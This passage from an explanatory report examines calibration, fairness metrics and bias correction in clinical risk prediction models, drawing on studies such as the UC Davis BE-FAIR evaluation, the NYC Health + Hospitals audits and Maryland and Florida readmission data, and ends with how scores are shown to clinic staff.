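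Two of the paper's statements about calibration also seem to conflict, but both can be true because the model greatly overstated everyone's risk. The results section reports "slightly better calibration" for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients, while according to the discussion, the model underpredicted risk for some groups compared with White patients. Every flagged patient had a score of at least 60, yet only 20.1% of flagged White patients and 33.5% of flagged Black patients were hospitalized. The scores were therefore too high for both groups, but less so for Black patients.

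Suppose that among patients with a score of 60%, 7% of White patients and 10% of Black patients are hospitalized. The score is 53 points too high for White patients and 50 points too high for Black patients, so it looks better calibrated for Black patients. If the clinic lowers the score to 7% for all patients with this score, it becomes correct for White patients and 3 points too low for Black patients. The 3-point difference between the groups was there before the change, and it affects who gets a call more than the overall error does, because staff decide whom to call by comparing patients' scores.

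### Correcting for balanced training data

The scores were so high because the team trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. Developers often balance data this way when an outcome is rare, because a model can otherwise reach high accuracy by predicting that nobody will have it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, a rate of 5%. To balance the data, developers keep all 50 and a random 50 of the other 950, or one in 19. In the balanced data, 60 of every 100 patients with a model score of 60% have the outcome and 40 do not. Those 40 stand for 40 × 19 = 760 patients in the original data. The true risk for patients with a score of 60% is therefore 60 / (60 + 760), or about 7.3%.

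*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives the general formula, which comes from Bayes' rule:

risk = sk / (1 − s + sk)

Here s is the score and k is the share of patients without the outcome whom the developers kept, 1/19 in the example. At UC Davis, at most 6.8% of patients had an admission or an emergency visit. If the training records had a similar rate and the team balanced them by randomly discarding patients without the outcome, a score of 60% meant a risk of about 10%.

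The correction lowers everyone's log odds by the same amount, about 2.9 in the example, because random discarding removes the same share of patients without the outcome from every group. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in log odds stays the same size after this kind of adjustment. Correcting the UC Davis scores would therefore remove most of the overstatement but leave the gap between Black and White patients, which balancing does not explain.

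The formula is exact only when developers discard patients at random and the model is otherwise perfect. SMOTE, a popular alternative to discarding patients, creates artificial ones by interpolating between real patients who had the outcome. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the formula does not work for SMOTE, which changes the characteristics of patients with the outcome as well as their number. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that the formula can also fail for random forests, which average many decision trees. A clinic that doesn't know how a vendor balanced its data should fit a correction to recent patients' outcomes instead of using the formula.

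Balancing seems to bring little benefit to offset these problems. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models with and without balancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Three balancing methods lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and made the predicted probabilities less accurate. In a study of ovarian tumours, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that balancing moved the calibration intercept from about 0.06 to between −1.32 and −1.50, while the AUROC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. Lowering the threshold for models trained on the original data gave much the same sensitivity as balancing.

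### The 2020 audit in New York

NYC Health + Hospitals, where Ziring and colleagues developed their points table, audited its payer-agnostic score after Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings on the cost score. *Homegrown Safety Net System Predictive Model for Risk Stratification* (Li, NewtonDame and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted with actual heavy use of hospital and emergency care among 250,191 adults. It counted the top 5% of scores as high-risk, the cut-off the system used in practice.

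| Group | Share of patients flagged | Share of actual heavy users | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 44.4% | 40.5% | 29.0% |
| Hispanic | 22.9% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| White | 13.3% | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Other | 19.4% | 19.4% | 25.0% |

Black patients made up a larger share of the flagged group than of the actual heavy users, so the audit did not find the bias against Black patients that the cost score had. Hispanic patients made up a smaller share. Among Hispanic heavy users, the score flagged 27.5% of those with Medicaid but only 8.9% of those with no insurance. The heavy users it missed were more often women. The differences between racial and ethnic groups shrank when the team flagged only the top 1%.

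The score may have underpredicted risk for Hispanic patients, as Li and colleagues conclude, but these comparisons cannot establish that. Positive predictive values differed by less than 5 percentage points between groups, which suggests that flagged Hispanic patients were at about the same risk as other flagged patients. Petersen and colleagues show that even when a model predicts every patient's risk correctly, a group's share of the people above a threshold can differ from its share of the people who have the outcome. This happens if the group's cases are spread among many patients at moderate risk instead of concentrated among a few at very high risk.

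A calibration plot for uninsured Hispanic patients would help separate the two explanations. If their outcomes were higher than predicted, the score underestimated their risk and the system could correct it. If predictions and outcomes agreed, the available features were not enough to identify future heavy users in that group, and the system would need better information about these patients.

### Small groups and overlapping groups

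The UC Davis evaluation included 415 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, of whom 25 (6.0%) were hospitalized, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1% to 8.7%. If a model predicted an average risk of 4.5% or 8% for these patients, there would be too little data to show that it was wrong. A non-significant test in such a small group is therefore not evidence that the score works for it. Only 8 of these patients had an emergency visit, yet the group had the highest AUROC for that outcome (0.909), which the team suspects reflects its small size.

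*Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, a study of stroke patients in northern Israel, shows how little can be concluded about calibration from a few dozen deaths. Its model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients and 15.6 among Arab patients, but 31 and 10 occurred, respectively. Taken separately, each group's deaths were compatible with correct predictions, and the test for a difference in calibration level between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.048).

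A risk score can also look worse calibrated for a small group than it is. Common measures of calibration error average the gaps between predicted and observed rates, ignoring their direction, and chance alone produces large gaps when there are few patients in each risk band. Petersen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing these measures between groups of different sizes and propose one that is less affected by sample size.

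*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) notes that models can perform particularly poorly for groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as race and gender. But a clinic that checks such groups soon has too few patients in each. Only about 180 multiracial patients at UC Davis were admitted to hospital, and dividing them by gender and neighbourhood quartile would leave an average of 23 in each of the eight groups.

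Checking calibration for one characteristic at a time can miss errors. Suppose 200 Hispanic patients have a score of 10%. Half are insured, with a true risk of 5%, and half are uninsured, with a true risk of 15%. Their average risk is 10%, so the score is calibrated for the group as a whole, but it overestimates risk for every insured patient and underestimates it for every uninsured patient.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to deal with this. A multicalibrated score is calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. The original algorithm compares predictions with outcomes in each group and band of scores, and shifts the predictions towards the observed rate wherever the gap is larger than the tolerance. Correcting one group's predictions can worsen calibration in another group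 that shares some of the same patients, so the algorithm repeats the process until no large gaps remain.

The largest medical test in a 2026 review was by Barda and colleagues, who adjusted two established scores, one for heart disease and one for fractures. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook et al., 2026) reports that each score's data covered more than a million patients of Clalit, an Israeli health organisation. Barda and colleagues grouped patients by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 people in each group. They tested the adjusted scores on patients whose data had not been used to make the adjustments, but not in any other health system. An average American health center has enough patients for only four separate groups of that size.

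Multicalibration also needs data that developers could otherwise use to train the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary calibration methods sometimes calibrated predictions across groups better than setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that predictions be right on average in each group. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) notes that multiaccuracy had already improved calibration in medical models, but that researchers had only theoretical reasons to expect the improvement to last when patients or records change.

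### Ways to correct a miscalibrated score

| Remedy | What it can correct | Does the order of the list change? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate everyone together | Scores that are too high, too low or too extreme overall | No | Recent outcomes |
| Recalibrate each group separately | Gaps between groups | Yes | Each patient's group, and enough outcomes in every group |
| Add features | Gaps that the new information explains | Yes | The information itself, and a refitted model |
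| Retrain on better data | Outdated or distorted patterns | Yes | Many patients, and a new check of every group |

The simplest form of recalibration adds one number, the calibration intercept, to every patient's log odds. Logistic recalibration also adjusts the slope. Either method takes little effort, and a small clinic could do it with a few hundred outcomes. Recalibration makes the scores more accurate for staff who read them as probabilities, but patients who had the same score before the correction will still have the same score afterward, even if they belong to different groups.

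In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) studied the recalibration of a model that predicts malnutrition in hospital patients at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. The model overstated risk, with a calibration intercept of −1.17. Logistic recalibration brought the intercept to −0.07 in 17,278 later patients, but it did not close the gap in intercept between Black and White patients, which was 0.10 before recalibration and 0.15 after.

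The gap between women and men narrowed from 0.61 to 0.11. A single correction would shift both groups equally and leave the gap unchanged, so either the correction differed by sex or the gap was already smaller among the later patients.

After recalibration, sensitivity at Mount Sinai fell from 75% to 35%, and to 27% for women. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but their scores were lower, so fewer reached the threshold. A clinic that recalibrates a score has to reset its threshold at the same time.

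Separate recalibration gives each group its own intercept, and sometimes its own slope. If a Black patient's odds are 14% higher than a White patient's at the same score, the Black patient's corrected risk rises from 7.3% to 8.2%, which may move them up several places on the list. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested separate recalibration of an American heart disease score in Singapore. Recalibration by sex and ethnicity improved predictions in one group of Singaporeans. In a second group, the recalibrated score still performed better than the original but gave inaccurate risks for Chinese men and women and for Malay women.

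Recalibrating separately by race also makes race an input, even if the original model left it out. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, note that explicit use of race often receives heightened legal scrutiny in the United States. A clinic might avoid using race by adding features that explain the gap, such as housing or care received elsewhere, although added features did not fix the diabetes model.

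Retraining requires more resources than any other remedy and makes the most sense when the original training data were unsuitable. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on balanced data needs it. Liu found that one recalibration step reduced the average calibration error of models trained with SMOTE from 6.1 percentage points to about 2, below that of models trained on the original data. But Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the miscalibration. A team that still has its original data can avoid the question by training without balancing.

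### Calibration to a biased target

All of these checks compare scores with recorded outcomes, so they cannot detect label bias. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost accurately but was still biased.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues demonstrated the problem using the national survey that includes blood tests. They used age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity to train a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes. Compared with a fuller measure that combined diagnoses with blood tests, the model underestimated diabetes in every group, and most severely among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race did not prevent the underestimates, because the model had learned each group's rate of diagnosis instead of its rate of disease.

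Recalibrating each group separately can make such a bias worse. Suppose 20% of the patients in each of two groups have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other, so the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. A score that gave everyone 15% would correctly treat the groups alike. An analyst who compared it with the records would find it too low for the first group and too high for the second, and would change it to 18% and 12%. The calibration plot would then be perfect, but the patients with less access to doctors would rank lower than before.

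The same could happen with hospital use in New York. Li and colleagues mention early evidence that Hispanic patients there use less care overall because of their insurance status, so recalibrating to recorded visits would keep these patients' scores low.

A clinic can look for this error by comparing scores with something that depends less on access, such as blood pressure or laboratory results from patients who have been tested. Developers who must use a flawed target can sometimes reduce the damage by changing which features they include. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe research on models that predict cost as a stand-in for need. It found that using only signs of current health, and leaving out demographics and past spending, can make the score a better guide to need. Such a score may look worse on a calibration plot of costs by group.

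## Missed patients, group thresholds and conflicting measures of fairness

A calibrated score can still miss more future hospital patients in one group than in another, so a clinic that works from a list of flagged patients also needs to check whom the list leaves out. Researchers can measure this in several ways, which often give conflicting results about which group is worse off.

### Four ways for groups to be equal

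| Measure | What must be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Equal flagging rates | The share of all patients whom the score flags |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity: the share flagged among patients who have the outcome |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is the share flagged among patients who do not have the outcome |
| Equal predictive value | Positive predictive value: the share of flagged patients who have the outcome |

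Statistical parity and demographic parity are other names for equal flagging rates, and predictive parity is another name for equal predictive value. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) warn that papers sometimes use such terms imprecisely, and advise readers to check which quantities the researchers compared.

The equal opportunity difference is the gap in sensitivity between two groups. If a score flags 50% of one group's cases and 40% of another's, the difference is 10 percentage points. The gap in missed cases is the same size, since the score misses 50% and 60%. The measure doesn't count false alarms, so a clinic could bring it to zero by flagging everybody.

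The UC Davis model shows how the measures can diverge. The table uses the hospital admission results from *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, at the outreach threshold of 60. The flagging rates are calculated from the other figures.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian American or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went into hospital | 4.4% | 8.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Flagged | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
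| Sensitivity | 39.2% | 51.1% | 35.1% | 30.0% |
| False positive rate | 7.2% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.1% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% |

Black patients were more likely than White patients to be on the list, and the score missed fewer of those who later went into hospital, so White patients were worse off by 12 points on equal opportunity. But flagged Black patients were also much more likely to go into hospital than flagged White patients. This difference and the calibration test both suggest that Black patients had to be sicker to get onto the list.

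The score missed 70% of admissions among Asian American and Pacific Islander patients, compared with 61% among White patients, even though flagged patients in the two groups had almost the same risk.

The results for Hispanic patients are easier to interpret. They were admitted to hospital slightly more often than White patients, yet the score flagged them less often and missed more of their admissions. The Hispanic patients it flagged were also at higher risk than the White patients it flagged. The only measure in their favour was their lower false positive rate, assuming a false alarm counts as a harm.

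### Why the measures conflict

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Take a group of N patients, of whom a share p have the outcome. The number of patients with the outcome whom the score flags is:

true positives = sensitivity × p × N

For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × N patients who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

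FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The UC Davis figures fit the formula for the false-positive rate. For Black patients, 0.089/0.911 × 0.665/0.335 × 0.511 gives 9.9%, close to the 9.8% implied by the reported specificity of 0.902. For White patients, 0.044/0.956 × 0.799/0.201 × 0.392 gives 7.2%, which matches the reported specificity of 0.928.

If UC Davis required the same sensitivity and the same predictive value for both groups, at the White patients' levels, the last two terms of the formula would be the same for both. But p/(1 − p) would still be about twice as large for Black patients, so their false positive rate would have to be 15.2%, compared with 7.2% for White patients.

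A score that satisfies equalised odds can also be unequal on another measure. If the score flagged 50% of future admissions and 8% of other patients in both groups, 38% of flagged Black patients would go into hospital, compared with 22% of flagged White patients. Equal flagging rates don't remove the conflict either. If the score flagged 10% of each group and a quarter of those flagged went into hospital, it would find 57% of the White patients' admissions and 28% of the Black patients'.

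Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, state that when outcome rates differ between groups, a model cannot achieve both equalised odds and equal predictive value, except in two cases that are of little use to a clinic. A perfect score would satisfy both measures, although it would still flag the groups at different rates. A score that flagged no one would satisfy equalised odds, but its predictive value would be undefined.

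The formula also shows how large a difference between groups is unavoidable. Hispanic and White patients at UC Davis had similar admission rates, so if the score had equal sensitivity and equal predictive value for both groups, their false positive rates would have differed by only about 12% (8.0% against 7.2%). The difference in admission rates therefore does not explain why the score did worse for Hispanic patients on several measures at once, and better information about those patients might reduce the gap.

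### Group thresholds in New York

A clinic that cannot rebuild its model can still change which patients it flags. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, tested two ways of doing this at NYC Health + Hospitals. They studied two models already in the hospital system's medical records software, one that predicted acute visits for asthma and one that predicted unplanned readmissions. For each model, they compared the share of cases missed by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The asthma model was most biased by race and ethnicity, and the readmission model by insurance, so the team tried to correct those biases.

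One method was threshold adjustment, which gives each group its own threshold. Suppose a threshold of 60 flags half of one group's past cases but only 7 of another group's 20. To flag half of the second group's cases too, an analyst sorts them by score, finds the tenth highest, say 52, and sets that group's threshold just below it. Because this leaves the scores unchanged, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) suggests such methods when the model cannot be changed, as when a vendor supplies it.

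The other method was reject option classification, which changes decisions only for patients near the threshold. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for the best interval around the threshold and flips decisions inside it. Within an interval from 55 to 65, for example, the clinic might flag everyone from the group whose cases the score misses more often and nobody from the other group.

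Mackin and colleagues set three conditions for success:

- The gap in missed cases had to be under 5 percentage points for every subgroup.
- Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, had to fall by less than 10%.
- The number of alerts had to change by less than 20%.

Threshold adjustment met all three, but reject option classification did not. With two groups, a reject option interval of 55 to 65 amounts to a threshold of 55 for one group and 65 for the other, so the two thresholds can't be set independently. Threshold adjustment can set them independently, which may be why it worked better.

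This is useful evidence for community clinics because it comes from a safety-net system, and the team also published a playbook for organisations with few resources. But the conditions are fairly loose. Accuracy is a weak test when the outcome is rare, since a model that flags nobody still scores well. The limit on alerts would allow 59 calls, which a clinic with staff for 50 may not be able to make. The conditions also cover only who gets flagged, so meeting them does not show that patients had fewer asthma attacks.

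Small clinics would struggle to apply the 5-point condition. At UC Davis, the score flagged 12 of the 25 American Indian or Alaska Native patients who were hospitalized, a sensitivity of 48%. Flagging one more or one fewer patient would have changed the sensitivity by 4 points, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 28% to 69%, so a group threshold based on so few cases would mostly reflect chance.

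Group thresholds also make group membership part of the decision, which raises legal questions when the groups are defined by race. Insurance status is easier to defend as a basis for extra outreach because being uninsured is itself a barrier to care.

### How equal error rates can harm every group

Coots and colleagues object to the whole approach. Their main example is lung cancer screening, where a scan can find cancer early but can also lead to needless biopsies, time off work and worry. They applied a standard risk model to participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, with a recommended risk threshold of 2%. As in the diabetes example, people above the threshold can expect to gain from screening and people below it to lose.

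| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above the 2% threshold | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| Share of cancers missed at 2% | 13% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| Threshold that would flag 62% of each group | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Threshold that would miss about 15% of cancers in each group | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

To bring the 44% down to 15%, doctors would have to scan Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.1%, for whom a scan probably does more harm than good. They would also stop scanning White people with a risk between 2.0% and 2.1%, and Black people with a risk between 2.0% and 2.3%, who could expect to benefit. Some members of every group would be worse off than under a single threshold. Equal flagging rates would do similar harm and would affect more Black people, whose threshold would rise to 2.6%.

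The expected harm per person is small. If a scan is just worthwhile at a risk of 2%, finding a cancer must be worth as much as 50 scans. Screening someone with a risk of 1.1% then has an expected value of 50 × 0.011 − 1, a loss of 0.45 scans. A Black person with a risk just under 2.3% who goes without a scan loses about 0.15. These losses are small because only decisions near the threshold change, which is also why adding race to the diabetes model brought small gains. The argument still seems right in principle, because it is hard to see why anyone should accept even a small expected harm to make two percentages match.

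This depends on the risk estimates being right. If the model underestimated the risk of Hispanic people, some of those at "1.1%" might really be at 2%, and a lower threshold would correct for that. A high share of missed cases can occur whether or not the model underestimates risk. Checking calibration can show whether it does, if the recorded outcome is sound, so it makes sense to do that before changing any thresholds.

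### When someone must be left out

The lung-screening argument applies less well to care management, where the threshold depends on staff time and patients just below it would probably benefit too. Lowering the threshold for one group therefore harms the patients in the other group who lose their calls, but not usually those who gain calls.

Coots and colleagues recognise this difference. They class care management as a programme with limited resources, and they are concerned about label bias in its algorithms, not unequal error rates. On kidney transplants, which are also scarce, they accept that policymakers may want some equality between groups even if a healthier Black patient then comes before a less healthy White patient. They ask only that policymakers make that choice openly and keep the estimate of kidney function accurate.

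The invented clinic with 1,000 patients, 60 future admissions and 50 calls illustrates the choice. Suppose that half of its patients have insurance, that 30 insured and 30 uninsured patients will be admitted to hospital, and that the score is well calibrated.

| Predicted risk | Insured patients | Of whom admitted | Uninsured patients | Of whom admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
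| 20% | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 60 | 6 |
| Lower | 415 | 14 | 425 | 20 |

With one threshold, the nurse calls everyone who scores 20% or above, which is 35 insured and 15 uninsured patients. The calls reach 15 of the 60 patients who would be admitted to hospital, including 11 of the 30 insured but only 4 of the 30 uninsured. Both groups have the same admission rate, so the gap arises because the score is worse at identifying future admissions among uninsured patients.

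To equalise sensitivity, the nurse would call 15 insured patients, all with a 40% risk, and 35 uninsured patients, including 20 with a 10% risk. The calls would then reach 6 future admissions in each group, 12 in total. This would close the gap of 23 percentage points, but the nurse would reach three fewer future admissions. Five insured patients with a 40% risk would also go without a call while uninsured patients with a 10% risk got one.

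A clinic cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether that is a good exchange. It might accept the exchange if it had reason to think the data were missing uninsured patients' admissions elsewhere, because their true risks would then be higher than the table shows. It might refuse if it trusted the numbers. It could also try to gather better information about uninsured patients, which might let it find more of their admissions while diverting fewer calls from other patients.

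Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who include two of the lung-screening critics, studied a similar choice outside health care. They imagined a city with $10,000 to spend on rides for people who might otherwise miss a court date and be jailed for it. Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city tried to get as many extra people to court as possible, it would help 730, and about 30% of the rides would go to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally would help 710, and giving Black residents 70% of them would help 620.

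The researchers surveyed 144 people online about these options. The equal split was the most popular, and only 19% chose the option that got the most people to court. The sample was small and the question was not about health, but the result suggests that many people would give up some total benefit for a more even distribution. A clinic could ask its patients and staff a similar question, with the number of admissions at stake shown beside each option.

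### Missed cases and false alarms in 10.6 million discharges

Error rates can mislead even when a clinic has decided which error matters most. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested three common readmission models on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. Two of the models, LACE and HOSPITAL, are points scores that hospital staff use to choose patients for extra help. The third, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses age and more than 100 other variables. The researchers tested the CMS model both as published and after retraining it on local data.

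| Model and state | Missed, White | Missed, Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% |
| LACE, Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| CMS as published, Maryland | 34% | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| CMS as published, Florida | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
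| CMS retrained, Maryland | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| CMS retrained, Florida | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

Every model missed a larger share of readmissions among White patients than among Black patients, and raised more false alarms among Black patients who were not readmitted. Patients from richer areas were likewise missed more often, and those from poorer areas had more false alarms. Taken at face value, these errors suggest that hospitals should do more for White and better-off patients and are wasting help on Black and poorer ones.

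Wang and colleagues think both conclusions would be wrong. Black patients had more other illnesses, longer stays and higher readmission rates (17.1% against 13.9% in Florida). The researchers suggest that some Black patients counted as false alarms were ill enough to need readmission but delayed going back, or went to a hospital in another state, which the data did not cover. They also suggest that some White patients used hospitals when their risk was not high. If so, the errors are partly due to label bias, and a hospital that reduced false alarms among Black patients would take help away from people who were sick.

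The study could not test that explanation, and there is a simpler one. When one group has higher risks overall, a single threshold will generally flag more of its members, both with and without the outcome. That alone tends to produce fewer missed cases and more false alarms. Both explanations may be partly true, and either would produce the same pattern of error rates.

Retraining the CMS model on local data narrowed the racial gap in missed cases from 10 points to 5 in Maryland and from 18 or 19 to 13 in Florida. The gaps also varied widely between hospitals, so a vendor's statewide or national figures may not describe any particular clinic. They tended to be smaller in hospitals where more of the patients were Black. However, in Maryland hospitals where over 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were above average for both Black and White patients, so equal errors there did not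 indicate good care.

The table is less useful for choosing between models. The CMS models missed far fewer readmissions than LACE largely because the researchers set their thresholds differently. The CMS thresholds also flagged around a third to a half of the patients who were not readmitted, and few hospitals could give extra help to that many people.

### Whether fairer predictions help patients

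*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to patients' expected outcomes after a model became fairer. The model is UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. If the risk is 2% or more, the doctor takes urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The original version used race as an input and gave Black children lower risk estimates. A 2022 version replaced race with the child's history of infections and the length of the fever.

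The newer version was significantly better on equal opportunity. It also changed many decisions. Of 112 Black children, 27 would newly get a catheter and 7 no longer would. Of 180 other children, 8 would newly get one and 35 no longer would.

The researchers then built a decision tree covering the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and the possible results, and gave each result a value based on what an insurer or patient might pay. The average value was almost identical under the two versions (0.9504 and 0.9499 on their scale). The gap between Black and other children fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which was not statistically significant.

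Because there were fewer than 300 children and the estimated gap halved, this result is weak evidence that the change made no difference. Values based on payments may also leave out much of what matters to a child or a parent. But the study shows that a large shift in who gets a procedure can come with a small shift in expected outcomes, so a better equal opportunity figure is not enough to show that patients are better off.

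Hardly any fairness measures take account of outcomes in this way. Matos and colleagues found 63 measures in 42 papers, and only 19 of them had been designed for health care. Just one, subgroup net benefit, weighed the good a flag does against the harm. For each group, it is:

net benefit = sensitivity × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold. A score of 60 at UC Davis corresponded to a risk of roughly 10%, which makes w 1/9, so one correctly flagged admission offsets nine false alarms. The net benefit is then about 36 per 1,000 Black patients and 10 per 1,000 White patients. Most of that difference is because Black patients were hospitalized twice as often, so it is not evidence of unfairness. Net benefit is more useful for checking whether a change in threshold would leave a given group better or worse off.

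Matos and colleagues recommend subgroup net benefit when there is a clear clinical reason for the threshold. They advise caution with equal opportunity and would report it only alongside the false positive rate. They advise against reporting equalised odds as a single number, because it hides which error rate differs between groups. They also argue that the goal should be a minimum acceptable performance for every group, rather than exact equality. A clinic could achieve equality without helping anyone, by making the score worse for the group it serves best.

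They are less convincing when they suggest that a measure that ignores recorded outcomes, such as equal flagging rates, might have exposed the bias in the cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Black patients were about 12% of that sample but 17.7% of those above the enrolment threshold, so comparing flagging rates would have suggested that the score favoured them. Comparing flagging rates among patients with the same number of chronic conditions would have revealed the bias. Matos and colleagues call this conditional statistical parity, and it is among the few measures they recommend.

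The evidence on methods for reducing bias is thinner than the number of methods suggests. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Researchers reported success in 86% of them, but each team defined success differently. None had tested its method in clinical use or asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that failures often went unpublished. Because of its cut-off date, the review does not cover the New York work on thresholds, which at least set numerical criteria.

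### Choosing a measure for a decision

The right measure depends on what a flag leads to and on which mistake does the most harm.

| The clinic's decision | Measure to start with | What to check beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to offer a test that everyone who would benefit can have | Calibration in each group, with one threshold where benefits equal costs | Missed cases, as a sign that the score lacks information about a group |
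| Whom to call when staff time is fixed | Sensitivity in each group | The total number of future admissions the calls would reach |
| Whom to send for an unpleasant or risky procedure | False positive rate in each group | Sensitivity, so that fewer false alarms do not mean more missed illness |
| Whether nurses can read a flag the same way for everyone | Positive predictive value in each group | Calibration near the threshold, since predictive value also depends on patients far above it |
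| Whether to trust a score whose target may be biased | Flagging rates among equally ill patients | Blood pressure or laboratory results |

For a list of calls, a minimum sensitivity for each group is often easier to justify than equal sensitivity. Suppose the invented clinic required its calls to reach at least one in six of the future admissions in each group. The nurse would call 25 insured and 25 uninsured patients, and reach 9 future admissions among the insured and 5 among the uninsured. The total would be 14, compared with 15 under a single threshold and 12 under equal sensitivity.

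## How scores are shown to clinic staff and patients

Clinic software can show the same prediction as a number, a colour or a place on a list, and staff may react differently to each. Even a careful reader could misunderstand a number such as the UC Davis threshold of 60.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* reports that care managers receive "predicted probabilities", but it calls the cut-off for outreach a "threshold percentile of risk" and gives it as 60% or greater. UC Davis Health also uses both terms in its public account of the model. A nurse could take a score of 60 to mean either a 60% chance of going into hospital or a higher risk than 60% of other patients.

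A patient who scored 60, the threshold for flagging, was near the 92nd percentile, since the threshold flagged about 9% of White patients and 8% of all patients, roughly 9,100 people. If 60 were a percentile, the threshold would have flagged 40% of patients, or about 45,700 people. A score of 60 also did not mean a 60% risk, because training on balanced data had inflated the scores. Only about 20% of flagged White patients were admitted to hospital, and at most another 12% had an emergency visit without being admitted. The true risk at the threshold was probably lower, nearer 10%.

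A nurse who believes the first reading may frighten a patient by quoting a risk several times too high, while one who believes the second may think the patient's risk is barely above average and put off the call.

### What each display hides

The table shows how software might present a UC Davis patient who scored exactly 60. The trend, map and contribution entries are invented.

| Display | What staff would see | What it hides |
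|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60%, or about 10% after correction | How the patient compares with others |
| Percentile | 92nd | The chance that the outcome will occur |
| Coloured tier | Red, "high risk" | The difference between a score of 60 and one of 95 |
| Ranked list | About 9,100th of 114,311 | How little may separate neighbours on the list |
| Trend line | 45 in March, 60 in June | Whether the patient's health changed or only the record |
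| Map | A dot in a dark-shaded district | Differences between neighbours, and anyone with no address |
| Contribution chart | A long bar for emergency visits | Whom the patient is being compared with, and what caused the risk |

Percentiles are easy to mistake for probabilities when the risk is high. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans, converts its predictions into a percentile score from 0 to 99. According to *Use of General Primary Care, Specialized Primary Care*, veterans in the top 5% had an almost 20% risk of admission within 90 days. About four in five veterans with a score of 95 or more were therefore not admitted in that time, even though the score looks like near certainty.

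A percentile can also stay the same while the risk it represents changes, and staff who see only the percentile cannot tell. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed veterans who scored at or above the 90th percentile. Of those scored in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020.

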